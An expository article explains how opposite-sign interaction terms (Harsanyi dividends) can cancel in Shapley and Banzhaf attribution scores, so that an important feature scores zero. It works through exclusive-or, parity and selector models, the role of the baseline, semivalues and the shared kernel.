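# How opposite-sign interaction terms cancel in Shapley and Banzhaf scores and hide an important feature

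## Dividends and how Shapley and Banzhaf scores share them

Shapley and Banzhaf scores divide a machine-learning model's output among its input features. An important feature can score zero if it strongly raises the output in some circumstances and strongly lowers it in others, because these effects can cancel. A reader who sees the zero will usually conclude that the feature is irrelevant.

Both scores come from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how a group of players should divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in the early 1950s, and John Banzhaf's came from a 1965 study of voting power. Researchers in explainable AI later treated input features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. SHAP, now the standard tool of this kind, reports Shapley scores.

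### From a model to a game

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from its floor area, age and location. To find out what floor area and age contribute without the location, we have to run the model without it, but most models don't accept an input with a missing value, so we need a substitute. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, lists the substitutes in use, including zeros, grey pixels, blurred image regions and averages over a dataset. Here, "baseline" means either one fixed input or an average over data. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) describe the averaging version in *ESENSC*. It keeps the present features at their actual values, copies the absent ones from a row of the dataset and runs the model, then repeats this for every row and takes the mean of the outputs.

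A coalition is a set S of features that take their actual values while all others take their baseline values. Its coalition value v(S) is the model's output with S present minus the output at the baseline, so the empty coalition has value zero. Hiraki and colleagues don't subtract the baseline output, so their empty coalition generally has a nonzero value. This doesn't affect the scores, which depend only on differences between coalition values. A model, an input and a baseline together determine a game, which is a list of 2^n coalition values for n features. With 20 features, the list has over a million values.

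The marginal effect of feature i on a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change when i joins. Every feature has 2^(n−1) marginal effects, one for each coalition of the other features. Two of them have names because they are easy to compute. The alone effect, v({i}), is the feature's marginal effect on the empty coalition. The left-out effect, v(N) − v(N without i), is the output lost when the feature drops out of N, the set of all features. Some explanation methods report only one of these. For example, occlusion blanks out one part of an image at a time and reports left-out effects.

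A null feature has zero marginal effect in every coalition, so it is irrelevant to the output at this input and baseline. Most features are not null, and their marginal effects can differ across coalitions in size and even in sign. Hiraki and colleagues point out that a mixture of positive and negative contributions is unusual in classical cooperative game theory but arises naturally when the game comes from a model.

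### Dividends

The economist John Harsanyi described in 1963 how to break a game into the amounts that each group adds beyond its smaller parts. These amounts are the dividends. For a single feature the dividend is the alone effect, m({i}) = v({i}). For a pair it is whatever remains of the pair's value once the single dividends are gone:

m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − m({1}) − m({2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}).

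For a larger coalition the rule is the same. Subtract from v(S) the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside S, and m(S) is the remainder. The number of features in S is the order of the dividend. Working the subtraction through gives a formula in coalition values alone:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. The signs alternate with the size of T. For three features the formula is

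m({1,2,3}) = v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}).

The dividends of all the subsets of S, including S itself, add up to v(S) because the recursive definition sets m(S) to the amount still missing. The formula gives the same result. When m(T) is added over all T inside S, the terms containing v(R) for a fixed R have the coefficient Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|), summed over all T between R and S. If S has k features that R lacks, this coefficient is (1 − 1)^k, which is 1 when R = S and 0 otherwise, so the total is v(S). No other set of numbers adds up to v(S) in this way for every S, as Behnam (2026) recalls in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, a paper on how much each stored memory contributes to an AI agent's success.

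*Faith-Shap* (2022) states the same fact in terms of unanimity games. The unanimity game for a set R has value 1 when every member of R is present and 0 otherwise. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are the dividends.

A positive dividend is a joint gain. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, illustrate it with the phrase "raining cats and dogs". A language model may respond to the four words together as a sign of heavy rain. Masking any one of them removes the whole effect, so the effect belongs only to the full group. A negative dividend means that the group yields less than its smaller parts would suggest, commonly because features overlap or conflict. For example, "boring" and "disappointing" overlap if each alone raises a negative-sentiment output by 1 and both together still raise it by only 1. The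 pair's dividend is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. When features conflict, each disrupts the other's effect, and the pair may have less effect than either would alone.

Larger groups can also have negative dividends. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) uses the example of a three-player majority vote, where any two players are enough to win. Each single player has a dividend of 0 and each pair has a dividend of 1. The three pair dividends add up to 3, but the three players together win only 1, so the three-way dividend is −2.

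The sign of a dividend depends on how a group's effect on the output compares with the sum of its smaller subsets' dividends, so it need not match the direction in which the output moves. Hiraki and colleagues give a two-feature game in which one feature alone lowers the output by 3, the other alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 1. The single-feature dividends add up to −1, so the pair's dividend is 1 − (−1) = +2.

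### The scores as averages and as shares

A Shapley score is an average of marginal effects over orders of arrival. Let the features join one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, and record what feature i adds at the moment it joins. The average is

Shapley(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S without i.

A Banzhaf score is the plain average over coalitions, with the same weight for each:

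Banzhaf(i) = [1 / 2^(n−1)] · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S without i.

Shapley and Banzhaf scores are both semivalues, which are averages whose weights depend only on coalition size, but their weights can differ a lot. With eight features, the alone effect has a weight of 1/8 in the Shapley score, because a feature comes first in one of every eight orders, and 1/128 in the Banzhaf score, because only one of the 128 coalitions of the other seven features is empty.

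A feature's Shapley and Banzhaf scores are averages of its contributions, so they can be zero even when some of those contributions are not. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a game with three features whose value is 1 when one or two of them are present and 0 when none or all three are. Each feature adds 1 to the empty coalition, 0 to a coalition of one and −1 to a coalition of two. Its Banzhaf score is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0. Its Shapley score, which weights the same four contributions by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, is also 0. Yet removing any one feature from the full input changes the output from 0 to 1.

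To see where such zeros come from it helps to write both scores in dividends:

Shapley(i) = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over all S that contain i

Banzhaf(i) = Σ m(S)/2^(|S|−1), summed over all S that contain i

The two forms agree because a marginal effect is a sum of dividends. When feature i joins a coalition C, it completes exactly the groups that consist of i and some members of C. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) states this as an identity: the marginal effect of i on C is the sum of m(T ∪ {i}) over all T ⊆ C. A dividend of order k therefore enters a marginal effect of i exactly when the other k − 1 members are already in C, and its weight in the average is the probability that they are. Under the Banzhaf rule, each other feature is present independently with probability 1/2, so the weight is 1/2^(k−1). Under the Shapley rule, i has to arrive last among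 the k members, which has probability 1/k.

Marichal and Mathonet connect the two probabilities. If every feature is present independently with the same probability p, the other k − 1 members are all present with probability p^(k−1). Setting p to one half gives the Banzhaf share, and averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley share, since the integral of p^(k−1) is 1/k.

| Order of the dividend | Shapley share per member | Banzhaf share per member | Total of the Banzhaf shares |
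|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 5/16 |

The Shapley shares of each dividend add up to that dividend, and all the dividends together add up to v(N), so the Shapley scores of all features sum to the full change in output between the baseline and the actual input. This property is called efficiency. It also follows from the orders of arrival, because the marginal effects in any one order cover every step from the empty coalition to the full input and so sum to v(N). Banzhaf scores are guaranteed to sum to v(N) only if the game has no dividends above order two.

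### Two small cases

Let f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero for both features. The coalition values are v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 6, and the dividends are the model's coefficients, 3, 1 and 2. Shapley and Banzhaf both split the joint dividend of 2 equally, so feature 1 scores 3 + 1 = 4 and feature 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2, which sum to the output change of 6. Averaging the marginal effects gives the same scores. Feature 1 adds 3 alone and 5 when feature 2 is present, which averages to 4, while feature 2 adds 1 alone and 3 when feature 1 is present, which averages to 2. The effects of adding each feature alone sum to only 4 because they omit the joint term, and the effects of removing each feature from the full input sum to 8 because they count it twice. All the dividends are positive, so nothing cancels and the scores summarize the features' effects fairly.

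The dividends matched the coefficients because of the zero baseline. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, show how much the scores can depend on what replaces an absent feature, using the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with two correlated features of mean zero. At the input (2, 1), a zero baseline gives Shapley scores of 3 and 2. With a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives 3.75 and 0.75 if the model's output is instead averaged over the absent feature's distribution given the present one. Both calculations use the same sharing rule but different games, and Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that no sharing rule can make up for a badly chosen game.

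The two rules first differ at order three. Suppose that three features have no effect singly or in pairs, but all three together raise the output by 6. The only dividend is then the three-way dividend of 6. Each feature receives 6/3 = 2 under the Shapley rule and 6/4 = 1.5 under the Banzhaf rule, so the Banzhaf scores add up to 4.5 and leave 1.5 of the output change unassigned. Banzhaf scores can also add up to more than the output change. Naudot and colleagues give a three-feature game in which the full input has the same output as the baseline, so efficiency would require the scores to sum to 0, but the Banzhaf scores are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1/4. The surplus arises because the game has a three-way dividend of −1 and the Banzhaf shares distribute only three quarters of it.

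The Banzhaf rule has a compensating property, which *Explaining by Removing* calls 2-efficiency. If two features merge into one, the merged feature's Banzhaf score is the sum of the two old scores. Merging two of the three features in the example changes the dividend of 6 from order three to order two, and the merged feature scores 3, which equals 1.5 + 1.5. Its Shapley score is also 3, although the two features scored 2 + 2 = 4 before the merger. Which property matters more depends on the use. If only the ranking of features matters, the choice of score may have little effect in practice. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that the two scores often rank features similarly in models built from decision trees.

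Every share in the table is positive, so under each rule a dividend always moves its members' scores in the direction of its own sign. A null feature scores zero because every dividend that involves it is zero. Any other feature scores zero only if it belongs to dividends of both signs and their weighted amounts cancel exactly, as in the exclusive-or model.

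## Exclusive-or models, where single and joint terms cancel

An exclusive-or model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The switches at the top and bottom of a staircase often control a lamp this way. Flipping one switch always turns the lamp on or off, but flipping both leaves it as it was.

### Two inputs

Take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The coalition values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 0. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out the dividends of a general two-feature game, and with these values they come to

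m({1}) = 1 − 0 = 1

m({2}) = 1 − 0 = 1

m({1,2}) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Each feature's Shapley score is its own dividend of 1 plus half of the joint dividend of −2, which gives 0. The Banzhaf scores are also 0, because both rules give the same weights to dividends of orders one and two.

The marginal effects behind these zero scores are as large as possible for a model that outputs only 0 or 1. Feature 1 has an alone effect of +1, because adding it when feature 2 is absent raises the output from 0 to 1. Its left-out effect is −1, because the output is 1 with feature 2 alone and 0 with both features present. Feature 2 has the same two effects.

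At the input (0, 0) with the same baseline, no feature differs from its baseline value, so every coalition value is 0 and both features are null. Both again score 0, so the scores cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found the same problem in Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope in each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a neural network that represented exclusive-or, with a baseline of zeros, it gave (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical scores. Their own method, which also scores pairs of features, distinguished the two inputs by a negative interaction at (1, 1).

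### Why a zero score does not make a feature null

The rule that a null feature scores zero follows from two premises.

1. A null feature has a marginal effect of zero in every coalition.
2. Shapley and Banzhaf scores are weighted averages of a feature's marginal effects.
3. Therefore a null feature has a score of zero.

The converse, that a feature with a score of zero is null, is false. Exclusive-or at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) is a counterexample.

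1. Feature 1 has a marginal effect of +1 on the empty coalition, so it is not null.
2. It has a marginal effect of −1 on the coalition {2}.
3. With two features, both rules give each of these effects a weight of 1/2.
4. Therefore feature 1 has a score of zero and is not null.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, accordingly call the null-feature rule "uni-directional".

A score of zero proves that a feature has no effect in any coalition if every coalition has a positive weight and the feature's marginal effects are either never negative or never positive. Under these conditions, the average can be zero only if every effect is zero. Ordinary voting games meet them, since an extra yes vote never turns a win into a loss, so a voter with a Banzhaf score of zero has no power. Machine-learning models are not guaranteed to meet them, so a feature with a score of zero may still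 affect a model's output.

People do infer from a score of 0 that a feature has no influence. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) write that a value of 0 "indicates no contribution" when they introduce Shapley scores, then construct models for which this reading is wrong. The earlier work they quote on this point makes only the valid claim that a feature with no influence receives a contribution of 0.

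### Efficiency and symmetry

We can also show that both Shapley scores are 0 without computing any marginal effects. The output at (1, 1) is 0, the same as at the baseline, so efficiency requires the two scores to sum to 0. The features are interchangeable because v({1}) = v({2}), and symmetry requires interchangeable features to have equal scores, so both scores are 0.

Efficiency alone would allow nonzero scores, because it only requires the two scores to sum to 0. If feature 1 always joined first, it would score +1 and feature 2 would score −1. If feature 2 always joined first, the scores would swap. The Shapley rule treats the features alike by averaging over the two orders, which gives both a score of zero. Any other method that is efficient and treats the features alike must also give zeros, so switching to one won't reveal that the features matter. Integrated Gradients is such a method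 here, since its scores sum to the output change and exclusive-or is symmetric in its two inputs.

The left-out effects can both be −1 because they are not efficient, meaning they don't have to add up to the change in output. Here they sum to −2, although the output hasn't changed. Any scores that do add up to the output change must total zero across the two features, even though each feature has a large effect.

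In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much broader result about efficient methods, which they call complete. Their result covers complete methods that are also linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. For model classes as rich as neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They add that running the model repeatedly can work better once the question is precise. In the exclusive-or case, running it at (0, 1) and (1, 0) is enough to show that each feature matters.

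Scores can also be zero without efficiency. Banzhaf scores are not efficient in general, and with more than two inputs they can be zero where efficiency keeps the Shapley scores above zero.

### Parity with more inputs

Parity extends exclusive-or to n inputs. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Let every input be 1 and every baseline value be 0. Then v(S) is 1 for coalitions of odd size and 0 for those of even size.

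The dividends are m(S) = (−2)^(|S|−1), which gives 1 for single features, −2 for pairs, 4 for triples and −8 for groups of four. This formula follows from a theorem in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) about product games, in which each feature i has a number a_i and the value of S is the product of its members' numbers, minus 1. The theorem states that the dividend of S is the product of (a_i − 1) over its members. If every a_i is −1, the game has value −2 for coalitions of odd size and 0 for coalitions of even size, and its dividends are (−2)^|S|. Multiplying the game by −1/2 gives parity, with dividends (−2)^(|S|−1).

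With three inputs, each feature belongs to one single dividend of 1, two pair dividends of −2 and one triple dividend of 4. Its scores are

Shapley: 1 + 2·(−2)/2 + 4/3 = 1 − 2 + 4/3 = 1/3

Banzhaf: 1 + 2·(−2)/2 + 4/4 = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

The marginal effects give the same result. Adding the feature changes the value of the empty coalition by +1, each coalition of one by −1 and the coalition of two by +1. The Banzhaf score weights these four effects equally, so they sum to 0. The Shapley score weights the first and last by 1/3 each and the middle two by 1/6 each, so they sum to 1/3.

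For general n, we can use the probability p from the previous section, with which every other feature is independently present. Feature i adds +1 if an even number of the others are present and −1 if an odd number are. Each other feature therefore leaves the sign alone with probability 1 − p and reverses it with probability p, a factor of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. With n − 1 other features, the expected marginal effect is

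(1 − 2p)^(n−1).

Marichal and Mathonet show that the Banzhaf score is this quantity at p = 1/2, and the Shapley score is its average over all p from 0 to 1. The Banzhaf score is therefore 0 whenever n is at least 2. The Shapley score is [1 − (−1)^n]/(2n), which is 1/n for odd n and 0 for even n. When n is even, the exponent n − 1 is odd, so the quantity is positive below p = 1/2 and equally negative above it. When n is odd, the quantity is never negative, and the Shapley score is positive even though half of the feature's marginal effects are −1.

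| Inputs | Output change | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Shapley score | Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1/5 | 0 |

Efficiency and symmetry determine the whole Shapley column, because n interchangeable features must equally share an output change of 0 or 1. The Banzhaf column follows from a result by Hammer and Holzman, which Marichal and Mathonet recall. If we approximate a game by a constant plus one coefficient for each feature present, and fit by least squares over all coalitions, the coefficients are the Banzhaf scores. For two-input exclusive-or, the best approximation is the constant 1/2, with both coefficients 0, because a value of 1 is equally common among coalitions with and without each feature. For the same reason, the best linear approximation of parity with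 more inputs is also constant.

The alone and left-out effects don't always reveal the problem either. With two inputs, they have opposite signs, which is a clear warning. With three inputs, both are +1, so an analyst who checked only these two effects would conclude that the feature always raises the output, although it lowers the output when exactly one other feature is present. The dividends also become very large. With ten inputs, the dividend for the full group is −512, even though the model's output stays between 0 and 1. This matters for any method that adds up the sizes of the dividends.

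### How the baseline changes the result

All these zeros depend on a baseline of zeros. If the baseline is instead the average output over the four possible inputs, each equally likely, it equals 1/2. Knowing that feature 1 is 1 doesn't change this average, since feature 2 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v({1}) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. By the same reasoning, v({2}) = 0. With both features present, the output is 0, so v({1,2}) = 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. The only nonzero dividend is the joint one of −1/2, so nothing cancels and each feature scores −1/4 under both rules.

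The SHAP documentation covers this case with a small decision tree fitted to 100 rows of balanced exclusive-or data. At (1, 1), the two features each score −0.25, and two other features that the tree doesn't use score 0. The first two features also score −0.25 each at (0, 0), where the output is also 0.

The score changes gradually between these two baselines. If each feature in the background data is 1 with probability p, independently of the other, then at (1, 1) each single dividend is (1 − p)(1 − 2p), the joint dividend is −2(1 − p)², and each feature scores −p(1 − p).

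| Probability that a background feature is 1 | Each single dividend | Joint dividend | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | −1.62 | −0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | −1.125 | −0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

An averaged baseline therefore removes the cancellation at (1, 1) completely only if each feature is 1 in at least half of the background data, because the single dividends are then zero or negative and don't offset the negative joint dividend. Many real features, such as whether a document contains a particular word, are 0 in most rows. In the table's second row, a single dividend of 0.72 and a share of −0.81 from the joint dividend add up to a score of only −0.09.

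When features are correlated, both scores can be zero without any cancellation. Suppose the two features are always equal in the data, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the mixed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then lie outside the data, although a method that replaces features one at a time still runs the model on them. If we instead average only over rows that match the present features, exclusive-or has output 0 in every coalition. All the dividends are then zero, so both features are null in this game and still score 0.

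### Whether the zero is only an artefact of the baseline

One objection is that the scoring rules are sound and the zero scores at (1, 1) come from using a baseline of zeros. With balanced data, the average baseline gives each feature −1/4, which correctly marks both as relevant.

The objection is right that the baseline matters, but −1/4 and 0 answer different questions, so neither is a distorted version of the other. With the zero baseline, the scores explain the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0). These outputs are equal, so the scores correctly sum to zero. It is a mistake, however, to conclude from a zero score that the feature is irrelevant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the general situation "disagreement without error". Its example is a model in which two features have an effect only together. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 when both start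 at 0, but gives the second feature all the credit when the first already has its actual value in the baseline.

Averaging also leaves the original cancellation in place. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that a Shapley score against an averaged baseline is the average of the scores against each fixed baseline in it. For exclusive-or at (1, 1), the four fixed baselines give these scores:

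| Fixed baseline | Output there | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Each feature's −1/4 comes from the one baseline in which only that feature differs from the input. The baseline (0, 0) still gives both features a score of zero, because the terms +1, +1 and −2 still cancel.

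Averaging over baselines can even create a near-zero score, because a feature's score may be positive against some fixed baselines and negative against others. Merrick and Taly found this in a model of hourly bike rentals with five features. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score against more than 60% of the individual baselines.

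Single and joint terms can still cancel in other models when the baseline is an average. For example, the model x₁ + 2·XOR(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at the input being explained, (1, 1). With the balanced average as baseline, the baseline output is 1.5 and the coalition values are v({1}) = 0.5, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = −0.5. The dividends are 0.5, 0 and −1, so feature 1 scores 0.5 − 1/2 = 0 and feature 2 scores −0.5. Feature 1 is not null, because it raises the output by 0.5 on its own and lowers it by 0.5 when feature 2 is present. With a baseline of zeros, the dividends are 3, 2 and −4, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 is the one that scores 0.

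In larger parity models, scores shrink because averaging dilutes a joint term, rather than because terms cancel. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) shows that three-input exclusive-or with a balanced average has no single or pair dividends, which also affects interaction scores that stop at pairs. With n inputs, the only dividend is +1/2 or −1/2 for the full group, and each feature receives 1/n of it under the Shapley rule and 1/2^(n−1) under the Banzhaf rule. With ten inputs, the Banzhaf score has a magnitude of about 0.001, although removing any one feature from the full input changes the coalition value by 1/2.

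A better response to the objection is to choose a baseline that fits the question and state it with the scores, as Mohammadi (2026) also insists in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*. Merrick and Taly give an example from a model that predicts loan defaults. When they compared a rejected applicant with all applicants, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, these features scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, while the highest-scoring feature rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know why the lender rejected this applicant. Choosing the baseline this way makes the scores easier to interpret, but opposite terms may still cancel.

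Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a relevant feature can have a Shapley score of exactly 0 under a uniform average. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. For every odd number of features from three upwards, they construct models with 0/1 inputs and outputs in which this happens. With five features, their construction yields at least 14 such models out of about 4.3 billion possible ones. They describe this bound as loose, so it doesn't show how common these models are. In their smallest example, at the input (1, 1, 1), the three features score 0.125, 0.375 and 0, and the feature that scores 0 determines which of the other two the model uses.

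## A feature that selects between two others scores zero under every semivalue

In the exclusive-or model, a joint dividend cancels single ones, and whether they cancel exactly depends on the weight the score gives each order. Two dividends of the same order can also cancel. Every semivalue gives them equal weight, so a feature whose dividends all cancel this way scores zero under every semivalue.

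### The selector at (1, 1, 1)

A selector has one input that decides which of two others sets the output:

f = (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃).

The output equals x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For example, a loan model might check salary for employees and profits for the self-employed, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant is an employee. The input here is (1, 1, 1), and the baseline is all zeros.

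| Features present | Model's input | Coalition value | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | – |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| 2, 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The dividends are the coefficients of the model written as a polynomial, x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃. Feature 1 appears in two pair terms, with dividends +1 and −1, so its Shapley score is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Feature 2 scores 1/2 and feature 3 scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which sum to the output change of 1. The Banzhaf scores are the same because no term contains more than two features.

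Feature 1 still has large effects. It raises the output by 1 when only feature 2 is present and lowers it by 1 when only feature 3 is present. But its alone effect (its marginal effect on the empty coalition) and its left-out effect (its marginal effect on {2, 3}) are both 0. In two-input exclusive-or, these effects had opposite signs, which was a warning sign. Here, a fourth input that the model ignored would have the same score, alone effect and left-out effect as feature 1.

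### Every semivalue is a weighted sum of order totals

A semivalue averages a feature's marginal effects with non-negative weights that add up to 1 and depend only on the size of the coalition. In *Ability to Separate Situations with a Priori Coalition Structures by Means of Symmetric Solutions*, Giménez credits the definition to Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981). Semivalues include the Shapley and Banzhaf scores, the alone effect, which puts all the weight on the empty coalition, and the left-out effect, which puts all the weight on the coalition of all other features.

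Let w_s be the weight of each coalition of size s. Then

Semivalue(i) = Σ w_|S| · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S without i.

We can rewrite this in dividends. A dividend of order k enters feature i's marginal effect on every coalition that contains the other k − 1 members. Among coalitions of size s, there are C(n − k, s − k + 1) of these, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The total weight of the dividend is

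q_k = Σ C(n − k, s − k + 1) · w_s, summed over s from k − 1 to n − 1.

This number depends on the order k but not on which features are in the group. All of a feature's dividends of order k thus have the same weight, and we can add them up before applying it. Their signed sum is the order total A_k, which gives

Semivalue(i) = q₁A₁ + q₂A₂ + … + q_nA_n.

The weight q_k is the probability that a coalition drawn according to the semivalue's weights contains a given set of k − 1 features. It is 1/k for Shapley and 1/2^(k−1) for Banzhaf, as before, and q₁ is 1 for every semivalue.

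Feature 1 of the selector has A₁ = 0, A₂ = 1 − 1 = 0 and A₃ = 0, so no choice of weights can give it a nonzero score. In general, a feature scores zero under every semivalue exactly when all its order totals are zero.

1. If all the order totals are zero, the weighted sum is zero for any weights.
2. Conversely, suppose that every semivalue of the feature is zero. For any probability p, we obtain a semivalue by letting each other feature be present independently with probability p. Its weights are q_k = p^(k−1).
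3. The polynomial A₁ + A₂p + … + A_n p^(n−1) is therefore zero for every p from 0 to 1.
4. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with more than n − 1 roots has only zero coefficients, so all the order totals are zero.

Giménez proves the corresponding result for all players of a game at once, and the argument also works for one feature at a time. By the same argument, a feature that scores zero for n different values of p scores zero under every semivalue, so we don't have to check them all.

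Equivalently, a feature scores zero under every semivalue exactly when its marginal effects average to zero within each coalition size, since a semivalue may put all its weight on one size. Feature 1 of the selector meets this condition because its only nonzero marginal effects, +1 and −1, both occur on coalitions of size one.

### The curve g(p)

The polynomial in the proof deserves a name, since it contains everything that semivalues can reveal about a feature:

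g(p) = A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + … + A_n p^(n−1).

The mean marginal effect, already used for parity, is a feature's average effect when each other feature is present independently with probability p. The Banzhaf score is its value at p = 1/2, and the Shapley score is its average over p from 0 to 1. It equals the alone effect at p = 0, when no other feature is present, and the left-out effect at p = 1, when all the others are.

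| Model, at all ones with a zero baseline | Order totals | g(p) | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input exclusive-or | 1, −2 | 1 − 2p | 0 | 0 |
| Three-input parity | 1, −4, 4 | (1 − 2p)² | 1/3 | 0 |
| Selector, feature 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selector's curve is zero everywhere, whereas the curve for exclusive-or is a straight line that falls from +1 to −1. Weights other than Shapley's and Banzhaf's can therefore give nonzero scores for exclusive-or, such as +1/2 at p = 1/4 and −1/2 at p = 3/4.

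Changing the weights can therefore undo cancellation between orders, but not within an order. A curve that isn't zero everywhere has at most n − 1 roots, so almost any p gives a nonzero score, but in exclusive-or the sign of that score depends on the analyst's choice of p.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses this curve to compute Shapley scores for models of graphs, such as molecules, from a compact approximation of the coalition values. The method evaluates each feature's curve at n or more points, solves for its coefficients and integrates the curve. The coefficients are the order totals of the approximated game, so the method computes these totals just before combining them into one score.

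### Larger cases

A feature's dividends can cancel within an order only when there are at least three features. With two, each feature has only one dividend of each order, so its order totals are all zero only if the feature is null. With three, feature 1's order totals are all zero only if m({1}) = 0, m({1,2,3}) = 0 and m({1,3}) = −m({1,2}). Its marginal effects when added to ∅, {2}, {3} and {2,3} are then 0, c, −c and 0, where c = m({1,2}), so the selector's pattern is the only one possible.

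With four features, every feature can score zero at once without any of them being null. Giménez gives a game with this property, and it is the game of the model

f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄)

at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The dividends are +1 for the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} and −1 for {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each feature belongs to one positive and one negative pair, so all four curves are zero everywhere. Semivalues are linear, so we could add 100 times this model to any other model of the same features without changing a single score. Yet the marginal effect of feature 1 would change by 100 when feature 2 is present and feature 4 absent.

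Games of this kind form a large subspace of the space of all games. Amer, Derks and Giménez (2003), in *On cooperative games, inseparable by semivalues*, call this subspace the shared kernel and show that two games have the same semivalues exactly when their difference belongs to it. Its dimension is 2^n − n² + n − 2. With ten features, a game consists of 1,023 free numbers, one for each non-empty coalition. The shared kernel then has dimension 932, so all the semivalues of all ten features together determine only 91 independent quantities.

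A score outside the semivalue family can be nonzero for feature 1 of the selector if it treats features 2 and 3 unequally. When those features are present with different probabilities p₂ and p₃, the mean marginal effect of feature 1 is p₂ − p₃. Its sign therefore depends on which of the two the analyst gives the higher probability.

Another option is to put features into groups in advance and require the members of a group to arrive one after another. Suppose features 1 and 2 form a group and feature 3 is on its own. The possible orders are 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1, in which feature 1 adds 0, 1, −1 and 0, so its score is still 0. The other groupings don't help either. Giménez shows that grouping never produces a nonzero score for a four-player game in the shared kernel. With five or more players, it can do so for many games in the kernel, including all the simple games from which Amer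 and colleagues build it.

### Boolean classifiers and relevant features

The selector appears in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), which compares Shapley scores with the logical standard of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. For the selector at (1, 1, 1), the minimal sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant. The set {1, 2}, for example, corresponds to the rule "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1".

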